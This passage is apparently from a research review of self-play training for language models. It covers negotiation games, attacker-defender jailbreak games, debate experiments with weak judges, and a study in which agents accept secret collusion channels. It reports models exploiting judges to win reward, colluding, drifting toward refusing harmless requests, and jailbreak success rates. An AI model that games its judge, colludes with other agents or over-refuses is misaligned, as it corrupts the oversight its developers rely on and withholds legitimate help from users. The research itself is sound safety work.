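Scores rose 14- to 17-fold in self-play and 2.5- to 6-fold with crowdworkers, who were paid by the point. These increases are large mainly because GPT-3.5's initial scores were so low. GPT-4, without training on the game, averaged 4.3 in mixed self-play and 8.8 in cooperative self-play.

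In the mixed version, the model learned to close deals but hardly learned to bargain. Dividing the score by the agreement rate gives about 6 points per agreed game with people before training and 6.4 afterwards. Liao and colleagues likewise credit the gain to better rule-following and fewer invented items, not to strategy.

The model learned more from cooperative training, but much of what it learned worked only with a copy of itself. In self-play, 90 per cent of games ended in a split where neither player could get more without the other getting less. With people, only 38 per cent did, and scores with people began to fall before the tenth round.

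During training, mixed-objective conversations became shorter and used fewer different words. Cooperative ones became much longer because the models recited their exact values to each other, and some people didn't read the long messages in full and submitted lists that didn't match. Neither objective encouraged lying. The share of messages that GPT-4 labelled as false or inconsistent fell from 27 to 6 per cent in mixed games and from 24 to 4 per cent in cooperative games.

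Self-play added less after imitation training, as in GameSmith. A model first trained on GPT-4's mixed-objective games scored 4.2 with people. Two rounds of self-play raised its score to 5.8, but a third lowered it to 3.6.

### A convention that only copies share

Strict competition produced so few games with a positive score that Liao and colleagues relaxed the filter to also keep games in which the players agreed on a split and tied at zero. The scores still summed to zero, but a tie now added both players' records to the training data, so the players had a common interest in agreeing.

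Agreement in self-play rose because both copies made the same mistake. Each player listed the items the other should receive instead of its own. In the example, if both intend Anna to have the book and hats, she lists the balls and Ben lists the book and hats. The lists fit together, so the game accepts them, but each player gets what it meant to give away. With a human partner, who would list their own share, both lists would name the same items and the deal would fail.

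In preliminary tests with people, about 95 per cent of games ended without agreement. Liao and colleagues also ran 100 games against GPT-4 after each round and found no improvement. They attribute the convention to the shortage of successful games, because training on the few records that pass the filter reinforces whatever oddities those records contain.

### Attack and defence as a zero-sum game

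Developers want a chat model to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. In Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, this becomes a game called Self-RedTeam. One model plays both an attacker, which rewords a request, and a defender, which replies. The judge is WildGuard, a language model that classifies whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The idealised objective is

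$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(y_A,y_D)\bigr]$$

where $y_A$ is the attacker's request, $y_D$ is the reply, and the defender receives $r$ while the attacker receives $-r$. Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the judge would rate the defender's reply to every possible request as safe. The proof assumes that a refusal earns exactly 0. The defender can always refuse, so its equilibrium payoff is at least 0. If some request led to a negative reward, the attacker would switch to that request and push the payoff below 0, so the players would not have been at an equilibrium.

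The training reward has more parts. The defender gains for a harmless reply and loses for a harmful one. It also gains for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses for the reverse. The attacker gets the opposite of each of these rewards. Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmless, so the defender cannot succeed by refusing everything. The players also earn bonuses that are not zero-sum. Both earn one for correct format, and the attacker earns another for keeping a harmful request harmful or a harmless one harmless.

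The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful reply. On WildJailbreak, a set of deceptively worded requests, Self-RedTeam lowered this rate from 74.2 to 37.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the model answered fell only from 99.2 to 96.9 per cent.

When the defender was trained on a fixed set of attacks, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 50.5 per cent, higher than with self-play. Training against a changing opponent therefore helped on this test, though the two methods tied at about 10.5 on another test, DAN. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30 per cent in self-play. The full method also trains on ordinary conversation data. Removing that data lowered the attack success rate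 on WildJailbreak further, to 27.2 per cent, but also reduced the model's win rate on an instruction-following test from 36.9 to 21.0.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the model was exploiting the judge by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, as judge. On WildGuard's test set, the attack success rate fell from 30.3 to 15.6 per cent, compared with 17.9 per cent after training with WildGuard as judge. The gains are therefore unlikely to come from quirks of one classifier, although two classifiers can make the same mistakes.

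### Payoffs that are not opposites

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that zero-sum payoffs make the attacker's task too easy, because an attacker that wins whenever the defender replies badly only has to make it produce gibberish. Their method, AdvGame, gives the players different goals. On a harmful request, the defender should deflect by offering safe, related information, while the attacker tries to make it comply. On a harmless request, the defender should comply, while the attacker tries to make it deflect. Gibberish now helps neither player, so they share an interest in avoiding it.

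The attacker $\rho$ and the defender $\pi$ are separate models, and each maximises its own objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{att}}-\beta\log\frac{\rho}{\rho_{\text{ref}}}\right]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{def}}-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]$$

The logarithmic terms penalise drift from the starting models. A judge model compares two replies to the same request and picks the better one, so the program never computes the rewards $R$ directly. Training then makes the better reply more likely relative to the other. The attacker learns in the same way from pairs of reworded requests, where a rewording that changes the meaning loses to one that preserves it. Paulus and colleagues prefer pairs because language models compare two texts more reliably than they score one.

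Their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in per cent, were:

| Measure | Before training | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| Attack success, DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
| General helpfulness, Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 |

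AdvGame is clearly safer here, but it differs from Self-RedTeam in its payoffs, weights, judge and training algorithm all at once. The ablations suggest that the algorithm and the judge matter a great deal. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 8.5 per cent for AdvGame, but 30.8 per cent with a judge that scored one reply at a time. Rewards during training looked better with that judge, which suggests that the models were exploiting it. Attack success was 49.5 per cent when the current models, rather than a moving average of recent versions, generated the training games. With an attacker that learned only the required format, it was 16.6 per cent, so most of the fall from 69.6 per cent did not need an opponent that learned to attack. No ablation restored only zero-sum payoffs or only shared weights, so the contribution of each remains unknown.

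Training the attacker still helped, and *GPT-Red* (2026) supports this at larger scale. Its attacker trains alongside a collection of different defenders. In controlled comparisons, defenders became more robust when the attackers kept learning than when the attackers were frozen.

The swapped goals did not prevent excessive refusal. Llama-3.1-8B answered 98.8 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless requests before training, 72.8 per cent after Self-RedTeam and 69.9 per cent after AdvGame.

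### When attacker and defender share weights

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) argues that Self-RedTeam's equilibrium guarantees too little and that sharing weights between the players makes them compete less.

They object that the payoff at equilibrium doesn't distinguish a useless defender from an ideal one. A defender that refuses everything always earns 0. If the attacker sends only requests for which no answer could earn more than 0, the defender gains nothing by answering, and the attacker cannot reduce a refusing defender's payoff below 0, so these two strategies form an equilibrium. An ideal defender, which would answer every harmless request helpfully, also earns 0 against this attacker.

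This is true of the game in the theorem, but less so of the game that Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained on. In their game, refusing a harmless request earns a lower reward than answering it, so refusing everything is not the best strategy as long as harmless requests keep coming. A model can still drift towards refusing everything during training. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 52.8 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless requests after self-play without private reasoning, compared with 93.6 per cent after the full method.

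The objection to shared weights concerns the update. For one exchange, the combined gradient is

$$r(y_A,y_D)\,\bigl(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_D\mid y_A)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_A)\bigr)$$

If the defender resists an attack, $r$ is positive, and one training step makes the safe reply more likely and the attack less likely. If the attack succeeds, $r$ is negative, and the step makes the attack more likely and the harmful reply less likely. Two separate models would each receive only the update for their own role. In a shared model, both updates change the same parameters, so learning to refuse a kind of request may also make the model worse at writing such requests. La Malfa and colleagues call the result self-consistency, meaning that the two roles settle into compatible behaviour and the attacker stops finding new weaknesses.

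The proposed remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), freezes the original model and gives each role its own adapter, a set of added weights roughly 1 to 3 per cent the size of the model. ABS produced stronger attackers than Self-RedTeam. On 100 harmful requests, Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded against the untrained 3B and 7B Qwen models 18 and 9 per cent of the time, while ABS's attackers succeeded 35 and 24 per cent of the time. When each method's attackers faced the other's defenders, Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded 6 per cent of the time at both sizes, and ABS's succeeded 17 and 18 per cent of the time.

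The defenders improved less consistently:

| Attack success on WildJailbreak | Before training | Self-RedTeam | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

If shared weights were the main obstacle, separating them should help at every model size. Larger models may have enough capacity to keep the roles apart without separate weights. Adapters also change far fewer parameters than full training, which could explain why the 3B model kept its reasoning ability under ABS but lost some under Self-RedTeam. Training both roles with one shared adapter would show whether the separation or the adapter caused the difference. Some runs with adapters also collapsed into nonsense, such as endless exclamation marks.

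A follow-up, *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), measures how strongly the two roles' gradients conflict by taking the cosine between them, which is −1 when they point in opposite directions and 0 when they are perpendicular. In trained ABS adapters, the cosine for the shared weights was −0.005 on harmful requests, about one standard error from zero. Ordinary shared training gave a conflict of comparable size. Gradients this close to perpendicular barely cancel in any one step. Small conflicts could add up over a long run, but direct conflict between the gradients seems a weak explanation for attackers that succeed half as often.

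Separate weights do not prevent stalling either. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) gives the attacker and defender separate adapters and updates them in turn, ten steps at a time. Once the attacker's reward levels off, neither side improves, and more training risks fitting the defender to the attacker's narrow range of strategies. The researchers therefore use the version of the defender from the start of the plateau.

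### Letting the players vote

Summaries and stories have no answer that a program can check. In Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), *From RLVR to RLSVR*, the players themselves provide the reward, through a method called SpyRL. Four "civilians" receive a complete document and one "spy" receives a copy with a passage missing, usually a fifth of the text. All five write a summary, read each other's and vote for the player they think is the spy. A voter earns 1 for naming the spy and 0 otherwise. The writers' rewards depend on the votes they receive:

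$$r_{\text{spy}}=-\beta(m_{\text{spy}}-\bar m),\qquad r_j=\frac{\beta}{4}(m_{\text{spy}}-\bar m)-\lambda(m_j-\bar m)$$

Here $m_{\text{spy}}$ is the number of votes for the spy, $m_j$ is the number for civilian $j$, and $\bar m$ is the average number per civilian. Suppose the spy gets three votes, one civilian gets two, and $\beta=\lambda=1$. The civilian average is 0.5, so the rewards, which add up to zero, are −2.5 for the spy, −0.875 for the civilian with two votes, and 1.125 for each of the other three civilians.

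The voters cannot gain by agreeing on a scapegoat, because their reward depends on who had the incomplete document, which the program fixed in advance. In this respect the votes are better protected than a judge's opinion. But the reward does not depend on who wrote the best summary. A civilian could show that it is not the spy by including a detail from every page, which would make the summary worse. The game is zero-sum among the writers, but voters and civilians both gain when the spy is caught, so nothing in the payoffs discourages them from developing such a signal.

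Wang and colleagues tested whether votes follow quality by having GPT-4o rank the outputs of 100 summarising and story-writing games. Players with more votes had worse ranks on average. In a blinded test, ten doctoral students ranked stories from different models, and placed SpyRL's above the untrained Qwen3-4B's for 80 per cent of one set of prompts and 85 per cent of another. This is good evidence that the votes had not strayed far from quality for stories, though a longer run would give the players more time to find a signal. GPT-4o also compared SpyRL's stories with those of a model trained on GPT-4o's own grades, and preferred SpyRL's in 48.9 and 48.2 per cent of cases, so training on votes worked about as well as training on a strong judge's grades.

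In a mathematics version, where players write and solve a problem based on a partly hidden text, training raised the MATH500 score from 68.2 to 79.5 per cent when the voters kept learning. The score levelled off at about 72 with frozen voters and ended at 71.6 without a spy. The full method also raised the average on seven benchmarks from 41.4 to 50.4, but training without separate baselines for spy and civilian lowered it to 37.5. SPIRAL found similar damage when it removed separate baselines for each role. Transfer to story writing was limited, with GPT-4o preferring the mathematics-trained model's stories to the untrained model's only 40.9 per cent of the time.

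### How much collusion has been documented

Most language models will collude if given the means. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered agents in four-player games a secret channel to one other player, or secret strategic hints to share with that player. They told the agents that this was unfair to the remaining players. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every such offer but often accepted the same tool when it was described in neutral terms.

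These experiments did not train any models. The researchers supplied the channel, and the models' willingness to use it came from their earlier training and the prompt. The results show what deployed agents might do, but not whether rewards for winning would lead two opposing players to invent a way of colluding.

There is little evidence of both players' rewards rising through behaviour that defeats the purpose of the game. Strictly opposed payoffs make this impossible, and *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) gives that as a reason for using them in another shared-model safety game. La Malfa and colleagues warn of implicit collusion in Self-RedTeam, but they support this with a theoretical argument and a comparison of attack strength. An attacker can be weak without colluding, and Self-RedTeam's defenders did become safer.

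The closest documented case is the swapped lists in Deal or No Deal. Both copies followed a convention that got more of their records into the training data but made them useless as negotiators with anyone else. Liao and colleagues explain even this case as an accident that training amplified. They found the convention by examining how successive versions of the model played. The rising agreement rate in self-play had looked like progress, and the games against people and GPT-4 showed that the model failed with other partners but not why.

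## Debaters improved by preference training and by best-of-N selection

Even when two debaters cannot collude, either can win because the judge makes mistakes. Researchers test for this by making debaters better at winning and then comparing the judge's verdicts with known answers. If the judge becomes more accurate as the debaters become more persuasive, arguing for the correct answer still helps a debater win.

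Many of these tests use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories several thousand words long. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the question, the arguments and any passages the debaters quote. One debater defends the correct answer and the other defends a plausible wrong one. A program checks each quotation against the story, so a debater can quote selectively but cannot pass off an invented passage as genuine. The hidden story stands in for the knowledge people would lack when judging a more capable AI system.

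### Early results on persuasive debaters

An Anthropic update by Ansh Radhakrishnan (2023) described training versions of Claude 2 on this task by reinforcement learning. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's. Its reward was the judge's score for its own answer minus the score for the other answer, plus a bonus for general quality that later proved unnecessary. The debaters learned to win more often, but the judge was not clearly more accurate with strong debaters than with weak ones.

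Accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent on 500 new questions when the judge also trained on the correct answers. A judge that trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at 67 per cent, so the improvement came from the judge getting better at reading debates. But this training required labelled answers, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, strengthened debaters without training them. They mainly used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N arguments and a second model picks the one most likely to persuade the judge. For comparison they used consultancy, where a single model argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. With GPT-4-Turbo choosing the best of 16 arguments, the judges' accuracy was:

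| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

As debaters became more persuasive, the judge became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones. The judge's accuracy fell, however, as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest this happened because their models already argued well for correct answers, so selection had more room to improve the misleading arguments.

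These results depend on the checked quotations. Without them, Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge could not tell. The model judge was also easily persuaded. It agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90 per cent of the time, which made consultancy an easy format to beat.

### Turning the judge's confidence into training pairs

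In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first training run in which better debaters led to more accurate verdicts. Their debater was a version of Llama-3-8B, an open model, adapted to read long texts. They first trained it to imitate about 2,600 speeches by people and GPT-4-Turbo. Each debate has two turns, and both sides write at the same time, so only the second speeches can respond to the opponent's opening.

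Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, after correcting two faults. Its stated probabilities were overconfident, and it agreed with consultants 72 per cent of the time even before the consultants were trained. They fine-tuned it on 1,611 debate and consultancy transcripts with verdicts from human judges, though roughly a tenth of those verdicts may have been wrong. Its confidence then matched its accuracy much more closely. They kept the judge fixed from then on, and the debaters' self-play training did not use the correct answers.

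Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Like AdvGame's training, it learns from pairs of replies by making the better one more likely. To produce the pairs, they let each debate branch. One debater writes two alternative openings and its opponent writes one. After each of its openings, the same debater writes two alternative second speeches, which makes four complete debates. The judge reads each one and gives its confidence in that debater's answer.

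Suppose the confidences are 0.7 and 0.5 in the two debates that began with opening X, and 0.4 and 0.2 in the two that began with opening Y. Each opening's score is the average of its two debates, so X scores 0.6 and Y scores 0.3. The four debates provide three training pairs: the two openings, the two second speeches after X, and the two second speeches after Y.

Ordinary DPO uses only the fact that X beat Y. Arnesen and colleagues also use the margin. If two speeches have scores $C_0$ and $C_1$, the model should prefer speech $y_0$ to speech $y_1$ with probability

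$$P(y_0\succ y_1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(C_0-C_1)}}$$

where $\gamma$ is 7 for debate. For X and Y this gives 0.89. Had the scores been 0.60 and 0.58, the target would have been 0.53, and the pair would have had little effect on the model. In a trial round, this version beat ordinary DPO. The full training had two rounds, each of which added 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions.

Arnesen and colleagues tested saved versions of the debater on 433 questions it had not trained on. Against the other versions, its win rate rose from 31 per cent before DPO to 67 per cent at the end. When the debater argued against a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over training, far too much to attribute to chance. Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive. The judge sided with them 50 per cent of the time, up from 36 per cent, but its accuracy showed no upward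 trend.

### Three ways to argue without an opponent

A judge who reads a debate has two advantages over one who reads a single consultant. It sees evidence for both answers, and the speakers can attack each other's claims. To separate these, Arnesen and colleagues tested consultancy in three versions, all with the same trained consultants:

- In single consultancy, the judge reads two speeches for one answer and decides whether that answer is correct.
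- In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads the case for each answer separately, and a program combines the two verdicts. If the judge trusts every consultant too much, the errors largely cancel.
- In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together and can compare them directly, but neither consultant has seen the other's speeches.

The table gives the judge's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the saved versions. The easier questions are the 66 per cent on which the debater itself chose the correct answer before DPO.

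| Format | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68 | 73.5 | 56.7 |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72 | 79.2 | 59.3 |
| Double consultancy | 75 | 82.2 | 62.0 |
| Debate | 77 | 82.5 | 65.7 |

Letting the judge read both sides together, without either side responding to the other, therefore accounts for seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate. That is more than the four points gained by training the debaters. Debate's remaining advantage over double consultancy is almost entirely on the harder questions.

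### How an opponent changes what a model learns

The debaters and the consultants learned to use quotations differently. By the end of training, the debaters' speeches contained 96 per cent more quoted words. The consultants used 70 per cent fewer quotations, though this varied so much that the trend was barely significant. In the consultants' second speeches, 98 per cent of the quoted material had already appeared in their first.

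Arnesen and colleagues then asked an ordinary GPT-4o to judge the same models. If a model wins by exploiting one judge's quirks, its advantage should shrink with another judge. Across the saved versions, the debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, whereas the consultants' had a correlation of 0.51. Arnesen and colleagues infer that the debaters learned generally persuasive arguments, while the consultants learned features that appealed to the judge they trained with.

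The contrast probably overstates the difference between debaters and consultants. The consultants' win rates spanned about 14 points, compared with 36 for the debaters, and the same amount of noise lowers a correlation more when the range is narrow. The two judges also come from the same company and may share weaknesses. If they do, arguments that exploit those weaknesses would still produce a high correlation.

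Stronger evidence comes from a version with only one turn. The judge then reads two independent speeches in both debate and double consultancy, so only the models' training differs. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with debaters and consultants. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every saved debater than with every saved consultant, and the difference was statistically significant for all but the last consultant. Competing against another speech in training seems to make a model's speech more informative. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that a baseless claim is easier to recognise beside a well-supported one, so it earns less reward.

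### The small effect of rebuttal

In the original theory of debate, an honest debater wins by exposing the flaw in a lie. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign of this. Their judge was as accurate after one turn, before the debaters could respond to each other, as after two. Khan and colleagues likewise saw no gain from three rounds over one.

A debate between two copies of the trained model suggests why. The question was why a family was travelling together. One debater answered that the family were missionaries hoping to colonise planets, and quoted a character's plans for a community with many children. The other answered that the family wanted money, and quoted a grandfather who boasted of having made a hundred million dollars. In the second turn, each debater repeated its own answer and accused the other of misinterpreting the character the other had quoted. A judge who can't read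 the story learns little from these accusations.

This may be a limit of an 8-billion-parameter debater, and a stronger one might find the sentence that settles the question. Still, the experiment supports debate mainly as a way to compare evidence and discourage empty persuasion. It provides little support for the claim that lies are easy to refute.

### Selection in place of training

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, and a poor result could just as easily come from badly chosen training settings as from bad debate rules. Best-of-N selection can preview the effect of training with less compute because it doesn't change the model. If the selected replies are more persuasive but less often correct, training would probably have the same effect.

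In a 2026 forum study, the research group Arcadia Alignment applied this to both players. A proposer writes a solution, a critic attacks it, and in some versions the proposer then writes a rebuttal. A weaker model reads the exchange, and the proposer's score is the probability that this model gives to the answer "yes, the solution is correct". The critic's objective is to lower that score.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. No further sampling is then necessary to apply different amounts of selection. If the researchers draw $n$ times at random from a pool of $N$ solutions and keep the best, the solution ranked $k$th from the bottom survives with probability

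$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

When solutions are drawn at random with replacement from a pool of 50, the chance of drawing the top solution is 2 per cent with one draw, 18 per cent with ten and 33 per cent with twenty.

The strongest critique of each solution is selected first, and then the solution that scores highest after that critique. Suppose the judge gives solution A a score of 0.9 after one critique and 0.5 after another, and gives solution B a score of 0.6 after either. With an average critic, A scores 0.7, so the proposer should submit A. With the strongest critic, A scores only 0.5, so the proposer should submit B. The experiment measures how often the selected solution is correct, which is a more direct measure of what training would produce than the judge's accuracy is.

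### Exploitation without a critic

Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean. Sonnet answered each question correctly in at most 60 per cent of attempts. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B.

Without a critic, best-of-N selection on the programming problems raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of correct solutions, a clear case of judge exploitation. On the grid puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reversed the decline on the programming problems and helped with the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and grid puzzles, but on the Lean proofs it raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy.

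To test whether more text alone would help, the researchers also let a proposer without a critic reason for as long as the longest debate. It still did worse than debate on the programming problems and grid puzzles, but it did better on the Lean proofs, where long private reasoning matters more.

Choosing the strongest critiques or rebuttals made no measurable difference to overall accuracy. If this also held in training, developers could use an untrained critic, and self-play would be unnecessary. But the sample of 28 questions is too small to rule out a modest benefit, especially since heavier selection relies on fewer critiques, which makes the estimates noisier. The proposer may also have faced too little pressure to find ways around the untrained critic.

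Even the "unoptimised" critic's score was an average over 50 critiques of the same solution. A follow-up analysis found that this averaging had a large effect, while choosing the harshest critiques had little effect except on programming problems with rebuttals. Part of the benefit of adding a critic therefore came from pooling many critiques, which a single debate does not do.

### A counterexample with the wrong answer

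Stronger critics helped on five of the ten programming problems, usually by finding an input on which the program failed. One problem asked how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a branching network. The proposed program used a simple formula that happened to match the example in the question.

In a weak critique, the debater tested the formula on several small networks, miscalculated the result for one, and concluded that the formula matched there too. The judge still gave the program a score of 0.59. In a stronger critique, the debater used that same network, a centre with two end points, and stated that the true average was 4 while the formula gave 6. With this critique, the judge gave the program a score of 0.

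The program was wrong, but so was the critique's calculation. From the centre, the first step reaches one end point and the next returns to the centre. Reaching the other end point then takes 3 more steps on average, because each attempt has an even chance of going the wrong way and adding 2 steps. The correct total is 5. The calculation still persuaded the judge that the program was wrong, and a judge that accepts such a calculation might also accept one against a correct program.

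On another problem, even the strongest critic could not find a failing input and instead listed general suspicions about the search method. Selecting for stronger critiques on this problem made the proposer less accurate. The value of optimising a critic thus depends on whether it can find real flaws, because otherwise selection can only favour the most persuasive objections.

### Critics that may agree

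*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a second forum study, compared debate formats without selection or training. A stronger model solves a problem, and a critic from the same model decides whether to agree. In the full debate, both then write rebuttals. In the study's version of consultancy, the solver defends its own answer and does not have to argue for one it thinks is wrong. The judge, a weaker model, sees the whole problem and decides whether the solution is correct.

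The table gives the judge's macro-F1 score, multiplied by 100. Macro-F1 weights performance on right and wrong solutions equally, so if 60 solutions in 100 are correct, a judge that approves everything scores only 37.5, although it is 60 per cent accurate. The last column gives the difference in ordinary accuracy between full debate and consultancy, in percentage points.

| Task and models (debater / judge) | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate | Accuracy gain |
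|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 | 10.8 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 | 10.9 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 | 2.5 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 | 5.0 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 | 1.5 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 | 7.6 |
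| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 | 1.3 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 0.6 |

Elasky and colleagues count debate as successful in five of the eight pairings: both in logic, the first two in mathematics and the first in code. In mathematics, though, the comparison with consultancy makes debate look better than it is, because a solver defending its own answer made every judge worse. For gpt-oss, full debate scored no higher than showing the judge the solution alone. Rebuttals again added nothing overall, since the score fell in four pairings and rose in four.

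The size of the gains also depends on the measure. Julian Michael, a co-author of the Arnesen study, objected in a comment that F1 can favour a judge merely for approving and rejecting more evenly. According to accuracy figures given in the replies, the larger Qwen pair's gain of 15.5 points in macro-F1 in mathematics corresponds to only 2.5 points in accuracy. The gains in logic, and in code for the larger Qwen pair, are substantial by either measure.

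The accompanying preprint, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), reports that the gains came mostly from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings in logic and code, the judge's rate of approving wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected correct ones about as often as before. This matters for training because approving a mistake reinforces bad work. The critic helped only when it could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them.

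Even successful judges often erred when the critic did. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of this gap is probably because the questions a critic gets wrong are harder for the judge too. But a judge that approves whatever the critic approves gives a trained critic considerable power over the reward. Michael also objected that a critic free to agree is not a real adversary, so the design is closer to a grader with an assistant than to debate. Elasky and colleagues propose a reward scheme for future training in which a proposer and critic who agree get no reward, and both lose if they are wrong.

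People may judge debates of this kind better than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about unfamiliar technologies, with no hidden text. Human judges were right 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. Under consultancy, human accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, although that group started higher and had less room to improve. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

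### Where selection and training may part

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a 2026 study with small image classifiers, varies the strength of selection more finely. An agent names what an image shows and reveals parts of it to a judge, which sees only 4 of 36 squares. The agent picks at random from its best options, and narrowing that set strengthens the selection. With a fixed judge, consultancy became 3.1 to 22.8 per cent less accurate as selection strengthened, while debate's accuracy stayed level. Even at its best, debate was at most 2.9 per cent more accurate than consultancy without selection, so the opponent prevented exploitation but added little information. When the judge trained on the games, consultancy did about as well as debate.

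Best-of-N selection can only choose among replies that the original model writes. Suppose one reply in 10,000 contains a phrase that always wins over the judge. The phrase has a 0.2 per cent chance of appearing in 20 draws. A training run that samples 100,000 replies would produce the phrase about ten times and make it a little more common each time, until it appeared everywhere. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* makes the same point about behaviour so rare that best-of-N would never find it.

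A trick learned on one question can also spread to others in training, because every update changes the same model. Best-of-N treats each question separately, so it cannot show the model developing a habit that works on any question. It also cannot show forgetting, collapse or players cycling through strategies, because the model never changes.

Arcadia Alignment argues that the direction of change may still carry over to reinforcement learning. It cites research on reward models by Gao and colleagues, who found that accuracy follows a similar curve as reward rises under selection and under reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning goes further along it. This similarity is less certain when two players learn at once. Unlike in a realistic training run, the debaters also had no private reasoning. A critic often raised several false objections before a real one, and by then the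 judge had reason to distrust it.

Because of these differences, results from best-of-N selection could overestimate how well self-play works, by missing rare tricks, or underestimate it, by stopping before an adaptive critic becomes useful. Kenton and colleagues trained debaters by reinforcement learning and concluded that the key benefit of debate emerges only through that training.

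## Debaters trained by reinforcement learning against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues ran this training at Google DeepMind and published the results in August 2026. They compared a model that only had to satisfy a judge with one that also had to withstand a critic. They used a hidden answer key to check whether each model was still improving at mathematics.

### Reinforcement learning from AI feedback

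In RLAIF, a language model grades each output, and the grade becomes the reward. This requires no answer checker, so RLAIF can be used for tasks such as summarising long documents or writing code that is easy to maintain. It also suits AI agents whose attempts at a task run to millions of tokens, because people cannot read them quickly enough to grade them. In an online account of the study, Kenton and colleagues say they expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the training of the next.

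A fixed judge keeps making the same mistakes, and models learn to exploit them during training. In every set-up Kenton and colleagues tried, a single model trained on a judge's grades learned to exploit the judge. They suspect that strong training would lead a model to exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent.

### Alice, Bob and the judge

In the single-player version, a generator called Alice solves a mathematics problem, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. In the debate version, a critic called Bob writes a critique of the solution, and the judge reads both before deciding. One model plays both Alice and Bob, with different prompts. Each player reasons before writing, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning.

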